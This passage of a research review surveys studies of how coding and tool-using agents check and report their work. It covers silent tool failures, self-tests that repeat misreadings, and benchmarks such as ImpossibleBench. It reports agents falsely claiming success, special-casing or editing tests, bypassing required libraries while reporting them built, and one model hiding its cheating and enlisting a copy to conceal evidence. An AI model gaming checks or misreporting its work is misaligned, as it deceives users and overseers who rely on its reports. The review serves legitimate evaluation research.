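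By analogy, running tests on an old copy of the code may do little harm if the agent later reruns them on the right copy. If the test command always reports success, rerunning it won't reveal any failures, and it could be worse than having no tests.

### Silent failures in ordinary tools

Several studies suggest that tools in ordinary use sometimes return wrong results without reporting an error, though none gives a reliable overall rate. If such results are rare, experiments with planted faults could exaggerate the problem.

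*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sent slightly altered requests to commercial web services from 27 vendors. On one service that let users search for people by job level, "vp" returned 28,417 people and "vice_president" returned none. Both responses carried HTTP status 200, the standard code for success, so an agent could not tell a search with no matches from one the service had misunderstood.

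Whether a bad request failed silently depended heavily on how the vendor had published the parameter's rules. All 111 invalid requests produced an error when the rule was in a form that software could check, but 44 of 61 altered requests failed silently when the rule appeared only in a written description.

The researchers then gave such services to 12 models and followed 94 conversations that ended with zero results. The agent tried another value before answering in only 11 of them, and none of those attempts found the data. In 41% of cases, agents told the user that no such records existed, and in 12% they made up a figure, although most replies included some hedging. Li and colleagues reached the services through Monid, a company they are affiliated with, and the services they could test this way are not a random sample.

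*Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) audited scientific databases connected to agents through a system called ToolUniverse and confirmed 91 silent failures across 15 tools. For example, a service may return only the first part of a long list, which the agent then presents as complete. Most of the failures arose before the data reached the agent, with 52 in the databases' programming interfaces and 25 in the code connecting those interfaces to the agent. The agent generally told the user about explicit errors but often failed to mention that results might be incomplete. The researchers selected tools that already had suspected problems, so the audit does not show how common these failures are.

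In *Outcome Monitors* (2026), an automatic detector flagged 0.80% of 53,078 recorded responses from 427 public tools as possibly faulty. This is only a rough guide to how often faults occur, because some flags may be false alarms and the detector misses many faults. In a test based on real incidents, it caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about structured values, but only 6 of 27 where the corruption was inside plausible text. Test reports are mostly text, so a similar detector might well miss a false one.

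### When the agent cannot run the tests

An agent may notice that it can't verify its work and still not report this clearly. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied this with ImpasseBench, a benchmark that adds obstacles to the environments of 102 solvable software-repair tasks. In three of its twelve conditions, the agent can edit the code but has trouble testing it. To finish, the agent calls a completion tool and reports in a "verified" field whether the tests passed. The agent is expected to save any useful changes and set the field to false.

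| Obstacle | Runs | Ended with "verified" set to false |
|---|---|---|
| Test files are unreadable | 816 | 12.1% |
| Python environment is damaged | 448 | 37.3% |
| Commands stop working after an edit | 816 | 78.8% |

These runs came from eight models, including GPT-5.6. Across the three conditions, the share of runs that gave the expected response ranged from 11.9% for Kimi K2.5 to 60.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

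Not all of the remaining runs contained false claims. About 11% ended because the agent reached a limit, usually without any statement about verification. In some others, the agent never gathered enough evidence to establish that something was blocking the tests. An agent could also have tested its change another way, such as with its own script. This might explain why agents most often reported that their work was unverified when all commands had stopped working and they had no other way to test.

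Chen and colleagues also gave agents a tool for handing the task to a human, and counted its use as another acceptable ending. When commands had stopped working, acceptable endings rose from 78.8% to 97.9%. When the tests were unreadable, they rose only from 12.1% to 14.8%.

It is still unknown how often the record contradicts agents' claims of verification. Agents set "verified" to true in 5,674 of 16,107 runs, a sample that includes runs with no obstacle but excludes those with temporary faults. The researchers audited these claims and found evidence supporting 37 and contradicting 17, leaving the other 5,620 unresolved. The true share of contradicted claims could therefore be anywhere from 0.3% to 99.35%.

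A later experiment with Qwen3-Coder-30B included the same three kinds of obstacle. An AI reviewer examined 74 claims of verification and judged 56 supported, 2 contradicted and 16 unclear. Excluding unclear claims, 31% were contradicted in the first audit and 3% in the second. Neither audit used a random sample, so these percentages aren't reliable estimates of a general rate, but they show that many claims of verification had real support.

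### A falsified test runner

None of these experiments directly tests whether a coding agent notices a false pass. Researchers could test this by giving an agent a real bug and replacing the project's test runner with one that always prints a normal-looking success report. No published study appears to have done this.

*Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) reports the closest experiment in coding, in which a model from one company reviews the work of an agent from another. An earlier version of the harness could accept a clean verdict even if the reviewer had received only 1% of its input. A repaired version reported a delivery failure instead. Software can therefore catch one kind of false verdict, but the experiment doesn't show whether the agent would have questioned it.

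A falsified test pass would give a coding agent the result it is working towards, whereas a wrong share price in Kraishan's tasks usually brought the agent no closer to finishing than the right one. Agents might be less inclined to question a result that lets them finish, in which case the 58.8% would be too optimistic for coding. But a coding agent can often run the program itself and check whether the bug is still there, which could make a false pass easier to catch than a wrong price.

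The timing of the false report would probably matter too. If the runner always reports success, an agent that runs the tests before editing may wonder why they pass when the user has described a bug. If the false reports begin only after the edit, the agent sees the tests fail and then pass, as it would after a successful repair. The experiment would also need runs in which the tests really pass, to measure how often agents doubt a true result. It should also record whether the agent checks the result some other way, since an agent can have doubts without writing them down.

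## How much does a passing run of the agent's own tests prove?

In everyday work, a coding agent has no benchmark grader to check whether it has finished. It can run the project's existing tests, but these mostly cover behaviour that existed before the request. For anything new, the agent writes its own tests or short scripts and usually stops once they pass.

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that, on SWE-bench Verified, strong agents spent 35% to 37% of their steps on validation, while weak ones spent 12% to 19%. On tasks that only some agents solved, the successful agents also took slightly more steps (44.0 on average, against 39.6). Strong agents differ from weak ones in many other ways, so these figures don't show that the extra validation caused the extra successes.

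An agent's own tests have a particular weakness. The same model writes the code and the tests, and it bases both on the same reading of the request. Suppose an agent believes that every fourth year is a leap year:

```
def is_leap_year(y):
    return y % 4 == 0

assert is_leap_year(1900)
```

The test runs, calls the intended function and passes, although both the function and the expected answer are wrong. A correct function would fail it. More tests wouldn't help if the agent based their expected answers on the same false belief.

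### Tests that repeat a misreading

In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, five times per task. The 44% figure that Jarmak cites comes from these 1,000 runs. Another 750 runs tested extra instructions.

| Model | Runs that submitted a patch | Runs that solved the task | Tasks where all five runs submitted and none succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 |
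| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 |

The last column suggests that many failures were systematic. In one of these tasks, the astronomy library Astropy silently converted certain arrays to another type when a user added them to a table. The correct fix was to remove the conversion, which takes four lines. In each of its five runs, Claude decided to keep the conversion and add a warning, and spent 30 to 50 steps doing so. GPT-5 made the same mistake in seven steps. A test that checked for the warning would have passed every time.

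Mehta found that when a model consistently failed a task, its wrong patches closely resembled one another. The published comparison is with patches for unrelated tasks, which would have little in common anyway, so it makes the resemblance look more significant than it is. But the patches were also more alike than those for tasks where a model failed less consistently, which is better evidence that the model kept misreading the task in the same way.

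Programmers often recommend writing a failing test before fixing a bug. When Mehta told GPT-5 to do this in 250 runs, the share of solved tasks hardly changed, from 44.4% to 44.0%, while the average run grew from 10.5 steps to 17.2. The share rose by 4 to 6 percentage points in three projects and fell by 8 to 10 in the other two. The number of tasks where GPT-5 submitted every time and always failed dropped from 19 to 16. So the instruction may help with some kinds of bug, but it can't do much about a misread request, because a test based on the misreading fails at first and then passes when the agent makes the wrong change.

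Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured the quality of agents' own tests in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They had four models write test suites from a specification alone, then ran each suite on the developers' correct code. If the same model had also produced a wrong solution, they ran its suite on that too.

| Model | Suites that accepted the developers' correct code | Suites that rejected the model's own wrong code | Projects with wrong code to try |
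|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% | 20 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% | 10 |

Fable 5's test suites rejected the developers' correct code about 44% of the time but rejected Fable 5's own wrong code only 13% of the time, as one would expect if the tests and the code shared a misunderstanding. GLM-5.2's suites caught most of its wrong code, but they also rejected more than half of the correct code. The rates for wrong code are based on very few projects, and the 95% interval for Fable 5 runs from 1% to 29%. Some suites may also have rejected correct code over details that the specification left open.

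### Passing and failing self-tests

*FeatureArc* compares agents' own test results with hidden test results on a larger scale. Ten agents each built 73 features in 2 to 10 stages, which the researchers took from the histories of real projects in four programming languages. An agent kept its code and conversation from one stage to the next. It never learned the hidden results and received the next specification whether or not it had passed the last stage. Agents passed 62.7% of the first stages but completed only 28.5% of the features.

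Agents ended 73.8% of all stages with a passing run of their own tests. The table shows how often the new behaviour then passed the hidden tests.

| Stages | All | Ended on a passing self-test |
|---|---|---|
| All stages | 50.4% | 52.7% |
| After a passed stage | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| After a failed stage | 22.6% | 24.5% |

In each row, knowing that the agent's tests passed raises the chance of success by only one or two percentage points, so the tests barely distinguish correct stages from incorrect ones. The drop to 24.5% after a failed stage occurs mostly because far fewer of the stages that follow are correct in the first place, not because their tests are worse.

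The published rates also imply that agents ended on a passing run of their own tests in about 77% of the stages they got right and a false pass in about 70% of the stages they got wrong.

Agents that are better at coding might also be better at testing, and some stages are harder than others. To control for difficulty, the researchers compared agents on the same stage of the same feature, using the 161 stages where some agents ended on a passing self-test and others on a failing one. The hidden-test pass rate was 52.9% after a passing self-test and 47.9% after a failing one. For some agents, there was no useful difference. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent, passed the hidden tests in 68.6% of stages after a passing self-test and 68.1% after a failing one.

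A failing self-test was weak evidence too, since 45.2% of all stages with a failing final self-test passed the hidden tests. Agents ended 367 stages with a failing self-test, and in 321 of these they said the failure was unrelated or had existed before they started. They had run the same test on the starting code in only 23 of the 321. Given that pass rate, many of these explanations may have been right, but the agents mostly had no evidence for them.

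The coverage of an agent's own tests predicted hidden-test results better than whether those tests passed. When the agent's tests exercised every acceptance criterion in the specification, the stage passed the hidden tests 54.9% of the time, compared with 42.1% when they exercised only some. Among agents on the same stage, the gap was about 12 points (50.4% against 38.5%), more than twice the gap between agents whose own tests passed and those whose tests failed.

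Tests that covered every criterion still missed many errors, because a test can exercise the right feature but expect the wrong result. In 239 stages, an agent started from code that had passed so far, tested every criterion, finished with its own tests passing, and failed the hidden tests. Just over half of these failures came from wrong logic or a misread specification, and about a quarter came from a missed case or an incomplete solution.

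Unfair hidden tests probably don't explain most of the gap, although OpenAI found such tests in many SWE-bench tasks. The first author examined 60 of these stages, looking for a visible basis for the first expectation that the agent's code failed to meet. In 34 stages, a specification stated the expectation outright. In 12 it followed from the specifications, and in 14 from the code the agent started with. This was one person's judgement on a sample.

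Agents also missed the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, and their new tests seldom covered earlier stages. When they did notice the error, they repaired it in 34 of 50 cases, so finding a mistake seems harder for them than fixing it.

### Twenty requests in a row

Cuadron and Gupta built a benchmark, BOBA-Bench, to study what happens when agents keep building on work that nobody has checked. It has 280 chains of 20 requests each, taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent starts a new conversation for every request but keeps the code from earlier requests. Hidden tests grade its work on each request, and the agent never sees the results. Ten models each attempted every chain eight times.

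The headline result is that agents complete 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of chains. These percentages count different things, and the paper contains two more that are easy to confuse with them:

| Average or range | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 95% | Single requests that start from correct code |
| 66% to 84%, depending on the model | Requests within a chain, starting from whatever code the earlier requests left |
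| 51% | Chains whose final code passes every hidden test |
| Just under 40% | Chains that also passed every request at its own step and never broke a working test |

Much of the drop from 95% to 51% comes from compounding over 20 requests. An agent that succeeds at each request 95% of the time, and never repairs a failure, would get all 20 right in 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of chains, even if mistakes did no harm to later work. The real figure is higher partly because the final grade doesn't count mistakes that the agent repairs along the way, and partly because failures cluster in certain chains. On the first attempt, all ten models failed 16% of chains and all ten passed another 16%.

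The 66% to 84% range is lower than 95% because the grader counts a request as complete only if the agent also fixes any tests from earlier requests that were still failing. One unrepaired mistake can therefore count against every later request. The range includes this penalty as well as any real difficulty the mistake causes.

The specifications may be a weak point because a model wrote them from the hidden tests and other models audited them, but no human has reviewed them yet. The developers' own code passes every hidden test at every step, so the chains are solvable, but some tests may require something the specifications don't make clear. Cuadron and Gupta removed 14 chains because a hidden test depended on how the developers had written an earlier part.

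### Who wrote the code, and whether it was correct

Cuadron and Gupta found that agents built on their own correct code nearly as well as on code by humans. They were testing whether agents do badly on chains because they write messy code that is hard to extend. Agents got the same request on two versions of a project. The developers had written the earlier parts of one version, and the agent had written those of the other, retrying until every part passed the hidden tests. Across eleven models, success on the agent's own code averaged 1 percentage point lower than on the developers' code, ranging from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher. The comparison covers 118 to 131 of the 140 projects, depending on the model.

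Incorrect code was a worse base. The next table averages the published results for the ten models in the ordinary runs.

| Earlier requests still failing | Success on the next request |
|---|---|
| None | 93.5% |
| One | 88.3% |
| Two | 82.4% |
| Three or more | 73.6% |

Some of this decline is due to difficulty, since a chain with several failures probably contains harder requests. A separate experiment controlled for difficulty by giving agents the request that came right after an undetected mistake, then giving them the same request on the developers' code. Agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often on the developers' code, depending on the model. This is the best estimate of how much a mistake harms the next piece of work. It is larger than the drop from 93.5% to 88.3%, possibly because the request came immediately after the mistake.

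On their own, agents eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed. Cuadron and Gupta list trust in self-written tests as one of four causes of failure, and report that these tests barely lower the chance of a mistake. The other causes are breaking unrelated behaviour (the most common for nearly every model), leaving out part of the specification, and implementing the wrong logic. The same models were also poor at reviewing finished code. Moving four of them to other agent harnesses did not help.

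Tests from another source did help. In one version of the experiment, the project contained the developers' tests for the earlier requests but not the current one. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 then completed 4 to 5 percentage points more of the next requests. Part of the gain may have come from names and conventions the agents could read in those tests.

### One message from outside

Cuadron and Gupta then told the agent after each failed request only that verification had failed, and gave it one chance to repair its work. Chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points across the ten models and was statistically clear for seven of them.

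The message seems to work because it makes the agent look again. Agents repaired 28% to 60% of newly failing tests during the next request when they got the message, compared with 8% to 30% when they didn't. Restarting the agent on the same code without the message did not help. After a successful repair, the next request failed no more often than on code that had been correct all along.

The repairs added 47 to 294 model calls per chain and raised the share of chains in which an agent broke a working test by 3 to 9 percentage points. Even when GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 were told up to eight times that something was wrong, with no further detail, they repaired only 54% to 59% of their failures, compared with 30% after one such message. Naming the failing tests once led to about as many repairs as sending that message three times.

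The message came from hidden tests, which few users have. A user who tries the program may see that something is wrong, but will sometimes be mistaken. To imitate this, the researchers randomly rejected some correct submissions by GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The work still passed after about 98% of these unnecessary repair rounds. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most 2 points, but rejecting half of them removed most of the gain. In this setting, an occasional false rejection did much less harm than an undetected mistake.

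### How often agents claim success falsely

The studies so far compare test results with the state of the code, while others examine what the agent tells the user. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied 9,876 runs by eight models on τ²-bench, a newer version of the customer-service benchmark described earlier. Advani counted a false success when a run failed and the agent's last message contained phrases such as "successfully" or "all set" without acknowledging any trouble.

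| Customer-service area | Failed runs | False successes as a share of failures | As a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | About 10% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | About 10% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | Under 1% |

Other papers usually quote false claims as a share of failures, but how often a user meets one also depends on how often the agent fails. The wording test is also crude. It agreed with human labels in 91.5% of a sample, but it would count a false success when an agent refunds the wrong order and truthfully reports what it did. Errors in the benchmark's grader can instead lower the count. Zhang and colleagues showed that the grader accepts some wrong work, and any false claims in those runs would not be counted.

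In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can inspect and change the device, so a false claim is easier to catch. That may explain the low rate, but telecom is the only area where the customer can do this, and it differs from the others in many other ways.

Advani also used AppWorld, in which agents write code to operate email, payment and other personal apps. The agent records "success" or "fail" in a database, so the count does not depend on the agent's wording. Among 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, the agent had recorded "success" in 75.8%. This figure is high partly because it covers only failures and excludes 3,120 runs in which the agent recorded nothing. It also comes from older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. Often the agent had read information from the apps without changing anything, and then declared the task complete.

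A false claim of success is hard to spot from the conversation alone. Advani asked five models to judge τ²-bench runs. They separated false successes from real ones only slightly better than chance, because they treated confident wording as evidence of success. A simple statistical classifier did much better. It flagged a tenth of the runs for human review and caught 72% of the false successes, though half of its flags were false alarms.

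*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) sampled reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' sessions with coding agents, and compared each report with the log of what the agent had done. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one claim that the log contradicted or did not support, and 100 contained more than one.

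One false detail in a long and otherwise accurate report is enough to count toward the 37%, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the work was wrong. Yang and colleagues also warn against treating it as a rate for the whole collection, since some claims could not be settled and the developers had volunteered to publish their sessions.

### Claims with and without a signal behind them

To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, Yang and colleagues separately collected 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent overstated what its work had achieved, though it had often done real work. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done".

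Some of these claims rested on a success signal that was real but misleading. Others had no such signal behind them. The cases below include both kinds:

| What the agent reported | What it had to go on | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A plugin "should start normally" | A passing test that used a stand-in for the real program | The plugin hung when the user started it |
| The code was "All clean" | One line left after the agent filtered a style checker's output | The line showed only that the checker had run, and a later check found an error |
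| Production was "deployed and healthy" | A genuine health check of an older version | The new version had not started |
| Users would now see all the serious security findings | Its own edit, which raised a default limit | The search page still asked for 100 results at a time |
| It had added a tooltip in seven places | For one of them, only an import of the tooltip code | That button had no tooltip |
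| The number of pending tasks had risen from 6 to 14 | Four newly created files | The total was 10 |

In the first three cases, a better check or the full output of the existing one could have corrected the agent. In the last three, the agent had no success signal for the point in question. A better test suite might expose the missing tooltip or the unchanged search page if the agent ran it, but it would not correct the number of pending tasks, because someone has to compare the report with the files or the log to do that.

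Yang and colleagues did not count claims by this distinction, so the proportions are unknown. In the largest group of overstated achievements, with 110 claims, the agent called work complete when part of it was missing. Some of these claims had passing tests behind them, and others had no support. Only 13 of the 339 claims misstated whether or when the agent had taken an action, or what the action had changed. Cases that users challenge and agents admit may not be typical, so the low count is weak evidence that outright invention is rare.

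Comparing reports with logs can be partly automated. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that looks for the kinds of mismatch they had found. It caught 87% of the unsupported claims in the sampled reports, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. The same model caught 60% when asked simply to find unfaithful claims. Such a detector can show that a claim goes beyond the log, but not that the code works.

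The clearest examples of agents claiming success without a success signal involve a check that never took place. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real sessions and reports that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. In some, the agent told the user that a reviewing agent had approved the work when it had not. The 2% is much lower than the 37% in the SWE-chat sample because it counts only severe cases, while the 37% would include a report with just one miscounted list.

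## Is the agent misled by the check, or working to satisfy it?

An agent's leap-year function may pass the test, which checks two years, but fail for 1900 for any of three reasons. The agent may wrongly believe that every fourth year is a leap year, it may have stopped thinking about the task once the test passed, or it may have deliberately written code for only the two years in the test. In each case, it reports that the function is finished.

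Researchers can look for a plan in the agent's written reasoning, check the log for anything it saw that contradicted the success signal, and check whether its final report mentioned the contradiction. They can also hide the test and compare the results. An agent with a false belief about leap years should write the same function whether or not it can see the test, but an agent that was fitting its code to the test can no longer fit it once the test is hidden.

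### Security holes that functional tests miss

An honest mistake is enough to explain many false passes. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave seven agent systems 150 Python tasks and collected 1,030 usable runs. Automated security checks flagged 252 patches that had passed the functional checks, and manual review confirmed a security weakness in 170 of them.

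In 82 of the 170, the agent left out a protection the task called for. In 52 it added a new weakness, such as a secret key written into the code, and in 36 it added a defence an attacker could get around. One task was to fix a program that built a shell command from outside input, which can let an attacker run their own commands. The agent limited the length of the input and renamed some variables, but the program still passed the input to the shell. The tests passed because they used only harmless inputs.

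Functional tests mostly check how a program handles ordinary inputs, while security depends on how it handles hostile ones. The agent in this example saw no failing test, and nothing published about the case suggests that it knew the security hole was still there. The study can't show how often current agents do this, because all the runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the researchers chose tasks to find varied failures, not a representative sample.

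### Building to the test

Having a check available can also change the work an agent does. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) studied this with GitHub's Copilot CLI, running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. The agents had to rebuild a data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of interface components, converting it from the web framework React to another framework, Angular, and delivering it as a reusable library. They could read the original's source code, so they did not have to guess how any feature should behave.

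The verifier was a suite of 222 browser tests that operate the table as a user would. A browser can't display a library on its own, so the tests run on a demo, a small application that should get its features from the library. The original table passes all 222 tests. The researchers compared three conditions:

- **No tests.** The agent never sees the suite, and the researchers score its work afterwards.
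- **Tests with a caution.** The agent can run the suite, but its instructions call the suite "a development aid, not as the goal".
- **Tests without the caution.** The instructions drop that warning and some other guidance. They tell the agent to finish when the tests pass and it has covered what the task requires.

Agents that ran the suite saw each test's name and whether it passed, but not its code. In every condition, the task file asked for reusable parts and ruled out a monolithic demo. Each model made three attempts per condition, for 18 runs in total.

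Ma and colleagues also checked whether the demo used the library for four features: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and keyboard navigation. The table gives each run's score out of 222 and, in brackets, the number of features that bypassed the library.

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 177 (0), 165 (0), 189 (0) | 148 (0), 166 (0), 173 (0) |
| Tests with a caution | 222 (0), 222 (0), 222 (0) | 221 (3), 222 (3), 161 (0) |
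| Tests without the caution | 222 (0), 222 (1), 222 (3) | 222 (3), 221 (4), 221 (3) |

With the tests available, 11 of 12 runs scored 221 or 222. In seven of those, the agent had written at least one feature directly into the demo, for a total of 20 features. For 12 of these features, the library contained its own version, which the demo never called. For the other eight, the library had no working version. In one GPT-5.5 run, the agent wrote a single 1,758-line file with no library, but its final report listed "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing" among the things it had built.

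### Proving that the library was unused

To confirm that the unused code really was unused, Ma and colleagues ran a no-op ablation. An ablation disables one part of a system to find out what depends on it. Here the researchers replaced the working part of a library function with code that does nothing, roughly like this:

```
setColumnWidth(column, width) {
  return;
}
```

The researchers edited the library function but kept its name and inputs, so the project still compiled. They reran the browser tests for that feature. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed, so the demo was not using the library's resizing code. In a Claude run with the same overall score, 12 of the 29 failed. The researchers repeated this for all 12 features with an unused library version, and no test result changed. For three features that did use the library, the same edit made between 7 and 15 tests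 fail.

The browser tests were sound but incomplete, because they did not check where the demo's features came from. A better test runner would have reported the same 222 passes. Running the tests on a demo that someone else had built with the library would probably have exposed the problem.

### What the 18 runs show about motive

Without the tests, the agents delivered real but unfinished libraries that lacked 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours. In one run, GPT-5.5 had access to the tests but never ran them, and it also delivered a real library, which scored 161. So the agents seem to have built something different when they worked with the tests, which would be surprising if they had simply misunderstood the request for a library.

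This comparison is weaker than it looks in the table. The runs without tests produced no demo that the suite could operate, so the researchers wrote one for each library and made it call the library's code, which left little chance for a bypass to show up. But the libraries from those runs did contain 23 of the 24 audited features, whereas eight of the 48 features in the other runs had no working library version.

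The agents' written reasoning gives mixed evidence. In one run, GPT-5.5 planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", and three of the run's features were missing from the library. In another run, Claude planned to find "the minimum implementation needed" by looking at the tests, but then built a library that its demo actually used. Ma and colleagues could read only summaries of the reasoning, because the providers encrypt the full text.

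This evidence does not show whether the agents lacked integrity or competence. Their plans to match the tests suggest that they knew what they were doing. Their reports that the library was complete suggest that they had not noticed it was missing, although an agent hiding the gap could write the same report.

Claude bypassed the library in two of its six runs with tests, both of them runs without the caution. GPT-5.5 did so in five of six, and the exception was the run that never used the tests. With so few runs, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in four even if the two agents were equally prone to it. All three of Claude's runs without tests included a package file for publishing the library and at least ten files of unit tests. None of its six runs with tests included either, even the four that didn't bypass the library. The study shows that this behaviour can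 happen on one task with one tool, but not how common it is.

### High scores on visible examples

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap when coding agents build other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. In ten of its tasks, the coding agent starts with an empty folder, a written requirement and two example cases. The researchers then run the finished product on six cases the coding agent never saw and score it from 0 to 100. Eleven of the 50 runs scored at least 90 on the visible examples but averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases.

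Overfitting to the examples explains only part of this drop. One coding agent did hard-code its two examples, but the unseen cases also covered requirements that the examples left out, and many of the programs barely worked. Across these tasks, 58% of the traced runs on unseen cases failed basic validity checks, nearly always because the program stopped with an error or timed out.

Another group of five tasks, in which the coding agent had to improve an existing agent, gives cleaner evidence because the visible and unseen cases came from the same pool. Scores rose by an average of 13.1 points on visible cases and 1.8 on unseen ones. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro added prepared instructions for the kinds of task it had seen and used keywords to choose between them. The resulting agent gained 59.4 points on visible cases and lost 15.1 on unseen ones. AgentSWE reports solutions fitted to the visible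 cases in 14 of these 25 runs.

A coding agent that fits the examples too closely is not necessarily being dishonest, since they are the only cases it can try. Removing the examples lowered scores in a follow-up on the PDF task, where all three products built without examples scored zero and those built with two averaged 34.3.

The final reports give a little more evidence about honesty. In tasks where the coding agent started from an empty folder or had to improve a working agent, 9 of 61 reports claimed completion when the coding agent's own records contradicted the claim. The coding agent had access to evidence that these claims were false, though it may have overlooked that evidence.

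### Tests that contradict the task

Researchers can test whether an agent will knowingly satisfy a bad test by making the test impossible to pass honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters existing benchmarks in two ways. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong answer, and in the "conflicting" version, two tests expect different answers for the same input. The agent can read the tests and is instructed to prioritize the written specification over them. An agent that passes must have departed from the specification, either by changing the tests or by writing code that fits the faulty test.

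The original study used repository tasks from SWE-bench and short programming problems from LiveCodeBench. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) and *EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) provide newer figures for the short problems.

| Model | Source | Tasks | Version | Impossible tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Zhong and colleagues | Repository | One-off | 76% |
| GPT-5 | Zhong and colleagues | Repository | Conflicting | 54% |
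| GPT-5 | Zhong and colleagues | Short | One-off | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Ghosh | Short | One-off | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Ghosh | Short | One-off | 5.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Ghosh | Short | One-off | 3.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Bobadilla and colleagues | Short | Both | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | Bobadilla and colleagues | Short | Both | 9% |

The studies used different instructions and allowed different numbers of attempts, so the table can't show that Sonnet 5.5 is worse than GPT-5. None of the three Claude 5.5 models passed a conflicting task.

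A pass proves that the agent broke the specification, but it doesn't show why. In the one-off version, an agent might decide that the test is right and the specification is out of date, as sometimes happens in real projects. That explanation is less likely in the conflicting version, because no consistent function can satisfy both tests.

Small changes in the instructions had large effects. On short problems whose tests conflicted with the specification, GPT-5 passed the tests 92% of the time with the loosest prompt and 1% with the strictest. The loosest prompt required the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible. Removing any mention of passing the tests still left GPT-5's pass rate above 85%. The strictest prompt required the agent to stop and explain any flawed test. On repository tasks, the strict wording had less effect, lowering GPT-5's pass rate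 from 66% to 54%.

GPT-5's exploitation rate on these conflicting repository tasks fell from 54% to 9% when it could end the task by flagging it for a human. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Much of the OpenAI models' exploitation may have happened because they had no accepted way to give up.

Hiding the tests cut the pass rate to nearly zero, since an agent can't fit its code to a wrong answer it has never seen. This confirms that the earlier passes depended on reading the tests. But hiding them also lowered scores on the ordinary, solvable tasks.

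### What agents disclose

An agent that exploits a test may still tell the user about it. In a pilot study, Ghosh ran Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, 36 times on impossible tasks. In 23 runs, the model reported that the task was not done. In the other 13, it claimed to be done, but its report disclosed the problem each time. No run hid a failure, but with only 36 runs, the true rate of hidden failures could be as high as about 8%.

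In nine of the 13, the model edited the contradictory test and mentioned this in its report. A label based only on its actions would have counted all nine as false claims. But some disclosures were not very informative. A user who reads that the agent "fixed a typo in the regression test" learns that the test changed, but not that the original tests contradicted each other.

In Ghosh's main study, models passed an impossible task 55 times, always by adding a special case to their code. The larger Claude models, Sonnet and Opus, accounted for 52 of these passes and never mentioned the special case while they worked. When Ghosh then asked for a final report that included "anything they should know", the models disclosed it in all 55 cases. The earlier silence is therefore weak evidence of concealment, especially since Sonnet and Opus mostly wrote no visible text during the task and the session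 ended as soon as their code passed.

These models apparently had enough information to recognise the problem early. In 16 of the 55 cases, the agent wrote the special case into its first version of the code, before running any test. The number of earlier failed test runs predicted special cases no better than chance, so the agents did not seem to turn to them after a long series of failures.

Ghosh also tried adding a single sentence to Sonnet's instructions. Sonnet had passed 22 of the same 60 one-off tasks without an extra sentence, but it passed 6 when told "This session is recorded" and only 1 when told not to special-case tests. Its success on ordinary tasks barely changed. The rule against special-casing worked at least as well as the warnings, so fear of being caught is probably not the whole explanation. Ghosh separately gave Sonnet a second tool and falsely described it as unrecorded.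 Exploitation did not rise, and Sonnet never used that tool to write a special case.

Bobadilla and colleagues required agents to state a reason for every command and file edit. The two open models they studied exploited or changed the tests in 49 of 400 runs, and disclosed this in their stated reasons in 44 of the 49. In three of the other five, the agent changed a test but explained only what was wrong with the test.

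Other evaluations have found active concealment. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* describes an evaluation by METR in which the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done. It had the highest cheating rate of any publicly tested model. METR adds that the incidents reported by OpenAI include attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR warns that a future model with fewer visible problems might only have learned to avoid detection. A clean record of disclosure is therefore more reassuring if the researchers also have a log that the agent can't edit.

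### A true test result in a false report

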